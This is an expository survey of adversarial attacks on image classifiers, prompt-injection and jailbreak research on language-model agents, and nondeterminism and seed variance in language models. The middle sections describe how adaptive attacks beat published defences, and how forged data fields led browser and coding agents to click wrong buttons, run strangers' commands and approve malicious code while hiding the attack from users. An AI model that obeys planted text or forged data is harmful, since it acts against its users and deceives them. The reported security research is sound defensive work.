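Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ran the first well-known experiments of this kind on deep neural networks in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. They had full access to several image classifiers and searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried, and it was usually too small for a person to notice. For example, a classifier labeled an altered picture of a school bus "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on a separate set of pictures.

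Goodfellow and colleagues replaced that slow search with a single step that follows from their linear argument. In a test on handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its errors. After training on such images, its error rate on them fell to 17.9%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so the improvement did not show that the defence would work against other attacks.

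In these experiments the attacker gave a digital file directly to the model. When a camera photographs a physical object, distance, angle and light vary, and any of these changes might spoil a delicate pattern. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a pattern could survive them. The researchers searched for a pattern that would work across many photographs of the same stop sign, limited it to printable colours, and confined it to a few patches that could pass for graffiti. When they put black and white stickers on a real sign, their model labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in all of the still photographs and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

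Eykholt and colleagues used stickers on a sign to show that crafted changes can still fool a model when photographed by a camera. The result is sometimes overstated. They knew the model's internals, the model classified pictures already cropped to the sign, and no car's braking depended on its answers. A car's software also has to find the sign in the street first, and it sees the sign in many frames.

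### Defences that failed when someone else tested them

Researchers soon proposed dozens of defences, and most reported excellent results. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine of these defences, all from one leading conference that year. Seven unintentionally relied on making the model's gradients useless to an attacker, which did not remove the underlying weakness.

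Suppose a defence rounds every pixel before the model sees it. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the calculated slope of the output is zero. An attack that follows the slope then fails, and the defence appears to work. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the slope, then apply it again when checking the result. If a defence adds randomness instead, the attacker can average the slope over many random draws. With such adjustments, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues had proposed it, did not depend on obscuring the slope, and its claims held up.

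An adaptive attack is one designed to beat a particular defence. Only tests with adaptive attacks provide much evidence about security, because real attackers can study the defence first. A test with an unadapted attack shows only whether the defence stops attacks designed without it in mind.

The field now has a decent common test for small changes to images, a public ranking called RobustBench. It runs a fixed combination of strong attacks on each network and also accepts evidence from adaptive attacks. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 8 steps out of 255, the best network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) classified about 74% of attacked images correctly, up from 46% for Mądry and colleagues' network. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record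 to about 75%. Such networks classify around 94% of unaltered images correctly.

A perfect score may be impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues showed attacked images to people and estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer clearly show the original object. The gap between 75% and 90% is still large for a problem with ten classes, tiny images and a precise limit on the attacker, simplifications that don't apply to language models.

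### Why prompt injection works

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, receives a sequence of text and produces a continuation. If an employee of the bank asks an assistant built on one to summarise an applicant's letter, the assistant's software joins the bank's standing instructions, the employee's request and the letter into a single sequence and passes it to the model.

Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give the bank's instructions more weight than the letter. Because this is a learned tendency, the model may still follow a sentence in the letter that closely resembles an instruction. A well-written database program avoids the same problem by accepting commands and data through separate routes, so it treats a customer's name as data even if the name spells out a command. *SPA* (2026), a proposal for more secure assistants, traces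 prompt injection to the lack of such a separation, since instructions and data share one natural-language channel.

An injection that would only spoil a summary can do more harm in an agent, which is a language model connected to tools for sending email, running programs or moving money. The software adds the result of every action to the model's input, and the model chooses its next action based on all of that input, including whatever a stranger wrote in a web page or a file. The attacker doesn't always need to give an instruction. *SPA* describes an agent that carries out exactly the steps its user wanted but sends the payment to an account number the attacker supplied.

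Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the users themselves try to get a model to break its developer's rules. Researchers often study the two together because the methods overlap.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities repeated the 2018 exercise on language models. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

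The original tests mainly replayed fixed lists of old attacks, or ran general-purpose attack programs with little computation and without adapting them to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used a program, often a language model, that generates candidate texts, scores them by how the target responds, and uses the most promising ones to generate the next batch. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

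Two of the defences change only the wording around the untrusted text. Spotlighting marks that text so that the model can tell it from the rest of the prompt, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it so that the model doesn't forget the request. A standard list of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's task as a step that had to come before the user's task, so reminding the model of the user's task didn't help.

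Defences that train the model on examples of attacks did no better. The attack success rate against one of them, MetaSecAlign, rose from 2% on the standard list to 96%. Four of the defences were filters, which are separate models that look for suspicious text. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. A good injection can read like an ordinary office memo, so a filter strict enough to stop it would stop real memos too.

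MELON, a cleverer defence, runs the agent twice, the second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the outside text probably caused it. The search beat MELON 95% of the time when the attacker knew the design and looked for texts that had an effect only in the first run. Keeping the design secret helped only a little, since the search still succeeded 76% of the time without any information about it.

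These percentages do not rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used a different test for each and picked the attack they thought most likely to work. They also set no serious limit on computing, reasoning that a defence isn't secure if a day's work on rented hardware can break it. On a subset of the scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded every time. With images, by contrast, a simple program that follows the slope beats any person. Text has no smooth slope to follow, because changing a single word can change the response completely.

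This makes good results harder to interpret for language-model defences than for image-model defences. If the attack program fails, the defence may be strong or the program may be weak. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most an evaluation can show is that it failed to break a defence, and that this failure is meaningful only if the evaluators tried hard. They still recommend filters as one layer of defence because they stop unskilled attackers.

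### A public competition with 1.8 million attempts

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces for a share of $171,800. The security firm Gray Swan AI held the contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several developers. The models appeared under invented names and used simulated tools. In one scenario, a participant posing as a patient tried to get a medical assistant to open another patient's records.

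Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them got a model to break its stated policy. That is about 3.4% of attempts. The published rates are higher because they use sessions as the denominator:

| Type of violation | Direct attack | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
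| All sessions | 5.7% | 27.1% |

In every category that allowed both methods, attacks planted in a file or web page succeeded several times as often as attacks typed directly to the agent. A plausible reason is that developers had spent years training models to be wary of users, but much less time training them to be wary of the documents users provide.

Every model failed at least once on every behaviour tested. The organisers then ran 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. A single attempt produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced one for nearly 100% of them on most models. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer. Attacks that had worked on the more resistant models also tended to work on the others, so a bank that switches supplier after an attack may find the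 new model vulnerable to the same text.

The contest rates are not a controlled comparison between models, because participants chose their own targets and skilled ones could concentrate on whatever paid best. OpenAI's o3 was added late, when participants already had working attacks, so the organisers warn that its rate may be too high. An automated judge first decided whether each attack had succeeded, with human experts available on appeal, and Nasr and colleagues found that automated judges can be fooled.

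### Injection rates in system cards

Some developers now publish the success rates of injection attacks in the system card, the document that reports a new model's test results. These rates have fallen sharply, though working out by how much takes some care.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, performed on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and a hundred would have been 38% and 99%. So a good share of the targets held out against repeated attempts, more than the single-attempt rate alone would suggest.

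Other tests of the same model gave very different numbers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later public competition in which 0.5% of all attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, counting even clumsy first drafts. In a browser test by Anthropic, with an adaptive attacker given 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the bare model and 1.4% against the model with improved safeguards. A writer could therefore honestly report the model's vulnerability as 0.5%, 1.4%, 4.7% or 63%.

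An attack's chance of success depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the agent used a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards on, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

The card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, compares several developers' models on one Gray Swan benchmark with up to 15 attempts per target. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes most of these results:

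| Model | Attack succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. The attack success rate for the previous Opus model, 4.8, was 5.5% on this test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic chose those scenarios, so they are not a random sample of what browser agents meet. Even if they were, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

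Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test included. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated in agent tests without the usual production safeguards. A low rate of successful injections evidently does not guarantee that a model will refuse malicious requests.

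The improvement looks real, because it appears on an outside firm's benchmark and across several generations of models. It is less clear how far it extends, because the comparison comes from the developer that did best in it, and 15 attempts is far fewer than Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves. Rivals' claims are also hard to check. When VentureBeat compared the documents available around the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it found that OpenAI published a single score for one type of connection, based on known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

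### Forged data in place of forged orders

These rates mostly concern text that tries to give the model an order. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) studies a different attack, in which the planted text contains no order but imitates the facts an agent relies on, such as the name of an email's sender or the record of a check the agent has already carried out.

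An agent's tools deliver information as structured records. An email, for example, has a sender field, which the mail service fills in, and a body, which anyone can write. A conventional program reads the punctuation between them by exact rules, so text in the body can't end the field. A language model only estimates where one field stops and the next starts. If the body contains text that resembles the start of a new record, the model may process it as a second email from a colleague, even though the colleague never sent one. The imitation doesn't have to be accurate, and characters that a conventional program would treat as plain text often worked.

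Choi and colleagues first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on their own, with 157 short tasks such as naming the author of a comment. On ordinary structured records, the models returned the attacker's false data in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks. On web-page data the range was 33.3% to 100%.

They then built agents on GPT-5.2 and compared the two kinds of attack. Planted orders succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attacks, even without added defences, while forged data succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attacks. A filter trained to spot injections flagged about a third of the planted orders and none of the forged data. A second model, which checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, let 94 of the 108 forged-data attacks pass because the agent was doing what the user had asked, but using false information.

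The 0.2% figure is somewhat doubtful because those 935 attacks came from an existing public collection, the kind of fixed test that Nasr and colleagues showed to be misleading. The 108 new attacks show that the defences miss a whole category of attack, but they don't show that the defences fully stop the old category.

Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on products in use. A planted product review made browser agents click a different button from the one they intended. A comment on a software project, made to look like a maintainer's, led coding agents to run a stranger's command. A forged record of a code review led agents to approve malicious code they had never looked at.

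The coding agents ask for permission before such steps, and the user sees a request with a sensible explanation that follows from what the model treated as fact. Users would have to check the original page or the code themselves to notice anything wrong, which is the work they had hoped to give the agent. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed the attack, that the researchers knew of no fix, and that nobody has publicly reported criminals using it.

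### Are the laboratory's attackers realistic?

Dziemian and colleagues point out that their contestants had an easier job than a real attacker. The contestants read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Someone who emails the bank doesn't know what the employee will ask the assistant or what tools the assistant has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates, which ran from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts across 13 models, an upper bound on vulnerability to one-step attacks and not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Choi and colleagues similarly assume that the attacker knows how the agent formats its data.

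This objection is right about frequency, since nobody can calculate from a contest how many of next month's emails to the bank will contain a working injection. It is less convincing as an argument that the weakness doesn't matter much, because attackers can often get the missing knowledge easily, for example by installing the same product and watching it work. Choi's team recovered even the formats that stay on the developer's servers, by prompting the models to output them.

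The contest rates are also low because they average over 272,000 attempts, nearly all of them failures on the way to a text that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a set of working texts, at least half of those that had worked on a given Claude or GPT model worked on it again. The 44 texts in the set that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. An attacker has to find a working text only once and can then send it to thousands of companies. People do plant injections on public web pages, and EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, showed that a widely used product could leak files because of one email.

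To win, contestants usually also had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final answer. In most of the 8,648 successful attacks, a user would therefore have seen a normal reply and not known that the agent had failed.

A better objection is that the software around a model can limit the damage even when an attack on the model succeeds. One approach, information-flow control, labels each piece of data with its source and keeps that label when the agent copies or summarises the data. Before a sensitive action, ordinary program code checks the labels. If the account number in a transfer came from a stranger's email, the program blocks the transfer, even if the model has approved it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a Microsoft system of this type, FIDES, as preventing indirect injection deterministically, meaning by fixed rules rather than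 a model's judgement.

Choi and colleagues' results support this, at a price. They measured how many forged-data attacks succeeded and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules on permitted actions | 22.2% | 81.4% |
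| Strict tracking of data origins | 0% | 36.5% |

Only strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent then failed at almost two thirds of its work. These failures are unsurprising, because paying an invoice means sending money to an account number that a stranger wrote down, and the program can't tell an honest invoice from a forged one by its origin. A looser version let 23.1% of attacks through because a programming error in the surrounding software dropped labels.

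The 36.5% figure comes from one implementation on one set of office tasks, and better designs may lose less. Dziemian and colleagues also want more work on such designs, because training alone has not made any model they tested immune. For now, how much is lost depends heavily on the assistant's job. The bank loses very little if the assistant that reads applicants' letters cannot approve loans or send payments, although a planted sentence could still slant the summary an employee relies on. An assistant meant to handle the whole application by itself needs those powers, so the bank has to choose between the second and third columns of the table.

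## Experiments that run the same system twice

A repetition experiment runs the system again with the same input and settings and compares the outputs. Any difference proves that the system is nondeterministic, but identical outputs don't prove that it is deterministic, because a later run under untested conditions might produce a different output.

Some of the variation in language models' output is deliberate. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours tokens with higher scores. At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but often it doesn't.

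### How a rounding error changes a sentence

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. With three significant digits, adding 1230 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1230, because 1234 rounds back to 1230 both times. Adding the fours first gives 1238, which rounds to 1240. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

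A token's score results from a long series of such sums, many with thousands of terms, and language models usually calculate them in a low-precision format. The common 16-bit format bf16 keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 8 and 16 it can represent only multiples of 0.0625, so the next number after 12 is 12.0625. If one token scores 12.0625 and another 12, an error of one step can tie them, and an error of two steps can reverse their order.

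The order of addition can change with the number of requests a server processes together. A server combines requests from many users into a batch and runs them on a GPU, a chip with many cores that calculate in parallel. A large batch contains enough sums to give every core its own, and each core adds from start to finish. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each long sum among several cores and then add the partial totals. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Software is batch-invariant if the batch size doesn't affect a request's result, and most software for running language models is not.

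Many engineers had a different explanation, that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order and the numbers are added in that order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, still refer to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results down to the last bit. It also points out that a language model normally generates text without any operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

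A controlled experiment supports the lab. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran fixed sequences of text through a small model twice alone and then in a batch of 32. The top-scoring token never changed between the two solo runs, but it changed in the batch at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%). At each of those steps, the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart. That test used fp16, a 16-bit format with eight times finer precision than bf16. In a comparison of formats on one GPU, bf16 produced 320 changes, fp16 produced 45, and the 32-bit format fp32 produced none.

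A server can be deterministic, always giving the same results for the same batch, and still give a user different answers to the same request, because the user doesn't control which other requests are in the batch.

### One prompt, a thousand runs

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model from Alibaba, at temperature zero. The responses, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts. The most frequent one appeared 78 times.

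All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City", and the remaining differences appeared later. The lab then replaced the model's kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 texts came out identical.

The variation disappeared when the lab removed the dependence on batch size, which is good evidence that this dependence was the cause. The experiment used only one prompt and one model, so it provides little evidence about how often users encounter the problem.

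Even a small rate of changes per token affects many answers. If each token has an independent 0.3% chance of changing, about 59% of 300-token answers contain at least one change. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of their model's answers to school mathematics problems differed somewhere when they ran the problems in a batch instead of alone.

One changed token alters what follows, because the model continues from its own earlier text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again with other requests in the batch. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

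### What it does to benchmark scores

Two texts can differ and still reach the same answer, so Yuan and colleagues measured how much accuracy varies. They tested four models at temperature zero on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They repeated each test in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for two of the sets, AIME'24 (30 competition problems) and MATH500 (500 problems).

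| Model | AIME'24, bf16 | AIME'24, fp32 | MATH500, bf16 | MATH500, fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, so their runs have more chances to diverge. On AIME'24, the length of their answers to the same problem also varied, with an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens.

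The 9.15 points on AIME'24 correspond to fewer than three problems, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, more than 90% of the first model's bf16 answers diverged somewhere across the configurations, yet its overall accuracy moved by only about one point. The variation still matters when researchers claim from one run that a new method improves a score by a point or two. A user of a single service would probably see less of it, because Yuan and colleagues also changed the hardware.

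### When the effect is negligible

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, examined the token probabilities behind the generated text. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of accelerator chip, in batches of 2 to 16. Each batch contained one of ten test questions, plus other questions to fill it. They ran each configuration 50 times. They compared the ten most likely tokens at every step up to where the texts first diverged, so that each comparison used the same preceding text.

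About 90% of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and about 1% moved by 5%. The first figure is high partly because most of the ten leading tokens have a probability near zero, and probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. Those between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 moved noticeably. The pattern was much the same for every model and chip, and for four versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

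The way scores become probabilities explains this. With only two candidate tokens whose scores differ by d, the logistic function gives the first the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

and a small error δ in d changes p by about p(1 − p)·δ. If δ is 0.0625, a probability of 50% shifts by 1.6 percentage points and one of 99% shifts by only 0.06. The scores themselves vary by similar amounts in both cases.

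At temperature zero, a small error in the scores changes the chosen token only when the top scores are nearly tied. If one token has a 70% probability and the other 30%, their scores are 0.85 apart, and an error of 0.0625 doesn't change the choice. When tokens are drawn at random, the same error shifts the 70% by about 1.3 percentage points, so roughly one draw in 77 would produce a different token even from the same random number. Fixing the random seed, which determines the sequence of random numbers, is therefore not enough to repeat a run exactly.

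The studies disagree about whether larger batches make the variation worse. Fu and colleagues found that they do, Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no effect between batch sizes of 2 and 64. The studies used different models and measures, and the exact dimensions of a calculation can matter more than a general trend. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching changed the gap between the two best scores at over half of the steps when the text was 256 tokens long, but at none when it was 512 tokens long, so testing only at 512 would have missed the effect.

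### The price of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab measured how much its fix slowed Qwen-3-8B, a much smaller model than the one in the Feynman test. Without the fix, one GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with an improved attention kernel took 42. Later accounts describe the fix as doubling the time or adding 61.5%, depending on the version.

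Other developers soon reduced the overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that deterministic mode slows SGLang, a rival to vLLM, by an average of 34.35%. In 50 trials of one test, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while its deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode also accepts a seed with each request, which makes random draws repeatable at temperatures above zero. LMSYS still recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

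An average slowdown doesn't show which users are affected. Gond and colleagues ran a server that processed 11 requests at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second. If the bank wanted repeatable answers only for its loan decisions, it would also slow down every employee using the same server to draft an email.

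Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text with the fast kernels and checks it afterwards. It periodically replays a fixed-size block of recent tokens, so that the additions always happen in the same order. It releases the tokens that match, and at the first mismatch it goes back and continues from there. Checking takes little time because the model can process existing tokens in parallel, and more than half of the requests had no mismatches. Requests that don't need determinism skip the check.

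*CoRun* (2026) pads the work so that the calculation always has the same dimensions. In its tests, LLM-42 was nearly as fast as padding, and sometimes faster, when few requests needed determinism. When all of them did, LLM-42 was slower than both padding and batch-invariant kernels.

Another option is to use more precise arithmetic, which leaves the order of addition alone but makes the rounding errors so small that they rarely matter. Yuan and colleagues estimate that 32-bit arithmetic (fp32) doubles both memory use and running time. Their method, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation, which takes 34% less memory than full fp32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

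Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty changed the model itself, training it to leave a wider gap between the scores of its two best tokens. This adds no overhead once the model is in use. Changed tokens fell by 35%, and the share of answers that differed fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Since more than a third of the answers still differed, this training reduces the problem but does not replace the other methods.

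Even the deterministic modes may not produce identical scores under all conditions. *Vosti* (2026) varied the batch size, the way the server splits long prompts and its reuse of earlier calculations, and found that scores did not match exactly in either vLLM's or SGLang's mode. This is consistent with the LMSYS test, which counted distinct output texts, because scores can differ slightly without changing which token is chosen. A claim that a product is deterministic should therefore come with a list of the conditions under which it was checked.

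### When the system includes more than the model

These methods make the model's calculation repeatable, but a deployed system also includes data feeds and other software. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) trace the variation in agents through several layers. A customer-support agent may look up an order, read the refund policy and either issue a refund or pass the case to a person. If the order database changes between two runs, the model receives different text, and fixing the random seed cannot make the runs match. The supplier may also have updated the model, or its serving software may have a fault, as Anthropic's did in 2025.

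To repeat an agent's run, its operator has to store everything the model received, including retrieved documents and tool results, and play it back to the model. If a bank did this for a refused loan application, it could check whether the model gives the same answer when it receives the same material. The bank still wouldn't know whether the agent would gather the same material if the customer applied again.

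### An argument for keeping the variation

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that suppliers shouldn't make identical output the normal goal. They say a language model assigns probabilities to a range of possible answers, and forcing it to give one answer hides how uncertain it is. They would rather keep the frequency of each answer stable, so that a model that gives a particular answer 80% of the time this week also does so next week.

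One study tested 17 models on four standard language tasks, each in its original wording and in reworded versions that should have the same answer. For each model, it compared a single answer at temperature zero with the majority vote of ten random answers. Majority voting kept more of its accuracy when the wording changed. Claude, for example, kept 85% to 91% of its original accuracy with voting and 79% to 82% without.

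This comparison sets one answer against ten, so it gives a reason to sample more than once but does not test reproducible kernels. Repeated sampling is compatible with reproducibility, because an operator can draw ten random answers with ten fixed seeds and take a vote, and a deterministic server will return the same ten answers and the same vote every time.

Joshi and colleagues make a stronger point about safety testing. If a model gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 200 at its normal temperature, a single run at temperature zero will probably miss it, and if it does, every exact repeat will miss it too. Finding such failures requires many different samples. They accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging, so the disagreement is mostly about what should be the default.

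### Training the same model again

The bank's reversal between January and April came from retraining, which can vary in many more ways than running a finished model. The random seed sets the random start and the order of the records. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) also lists the scheduling of work across machines, the software versions and the type of chip as sources of variation. All of these can be held constant on a small scale. Hatta cites a team that reproduced seven models exactly by recording the random choices made during training and replaying them. LMSYS and its partners also trained a language model twice by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, and got identical curves.

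Reproducing a run exactly shows that the engineers control the training process. To find out how much a result depends on chance, researchers change only the random seed and train again.

In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2019), Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

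Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Predictive multiplicity concerns disagreements about individual cases, whereas D'Amour and colleagues studied what happens when conditions change. They used stress tests, which alter the data in one chosen way that could plausibly occur in practice.

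In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier with different random seeds. On ordinary photographs, the copies were about 76% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of around 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy was about 20% and the standard deviation was around 2.4 points. They found a similar increase in variation among models that detect eye disease when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data.

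Most of the fall from 76% to 20% is ordinary distribution shift, since it occurred in every copy, whatever the seed. Underspecification accounts for the spread between the copies, which was modest for the pixelated photographs and very large for McCoy's sentences. The bank can reduce the spread by training several models and choosing among them with a stress test, but choosing won't help if all of them fail.

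Later experiments looked at where the spread comes from. Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen found in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) that changing a single bit in the starting parameters was enough for training to produce a very different model. Controlling most sources of randomness therefore does little to reduce the spread if one remains. Donglin Zhuang and colleagues found in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022) that overall accuracy hardly changed between runs, while accuracy on some parts of the data changed far more. They also found that fully deterministic training could be several times slower on some chips.

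Language models may be less sensitive to the random seed during pretraining. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of models, with nine new seeds for each of five sizes. Learning followed much the same course in all but a few runs. The largest model had 410 million parameters, though, and retraining a leading model just to compare seeds would be extremely expensive.

A stress test also reveals only weaknesses its designers thought of. If the bank trains ten models and picks the one that does best on applicants from another region, it has learned nothing about how that model will behave in a recession.

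### The same wrong answer every time

If a system gives the same answer on every run, users may take this as a sign that the answer is right. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) tested how far that is justified. They gave models each question from a multiple-choice general-knowledge test ten times, with random sampling turned on, and counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same letter at least nine times.

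At a temperature of 0.3, Mixtral 8x7B was consistent on 99% of the questions. It was consistently right on 70% of all questions and consistently wrong on 29%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller model, was consistent on 79%, and 73% of its consistent answers were right.

Raising the temperature to 1.0 made Llama consistent on only 50% of the questions, but 86% of those consistent answers were right. Its overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 64.5% to 61.6%. An operator could therefore use disagreement between repeated answers to decide which cases need human review. This method would be almost useless with Mixtral, which was still consistently wrong on 29% of the questions at that temperature.

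If a bank made its loan model fully deterministic, an applicant it refused would get the same answer every time they reapplied with the same details. The bank could reproduce the refusal exactly for an auditor, who would still have to find out whether it was a mistake. Determinism would also help an attacker, as Joshi and colleagues point out, because an input that fools a deterministic model once will fool it every time.

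## Experiments that test whether explanations are true

When a bank's model refuses an applicant and is too complex to read, staff who want to know why usually rely on a post hoc explanation, which a separate program produces after the decision. The explanation might list the inputs that counted most against the applicant. Such a list can look sensible and still be wrong. Its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes what determined the output, is hard to check because nobody knows the true reason. Experimenters work around this, for example by building a model whose reason they already know, or by damaging a model and seeing whether its explanations change.

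### How LIME and SHAP work

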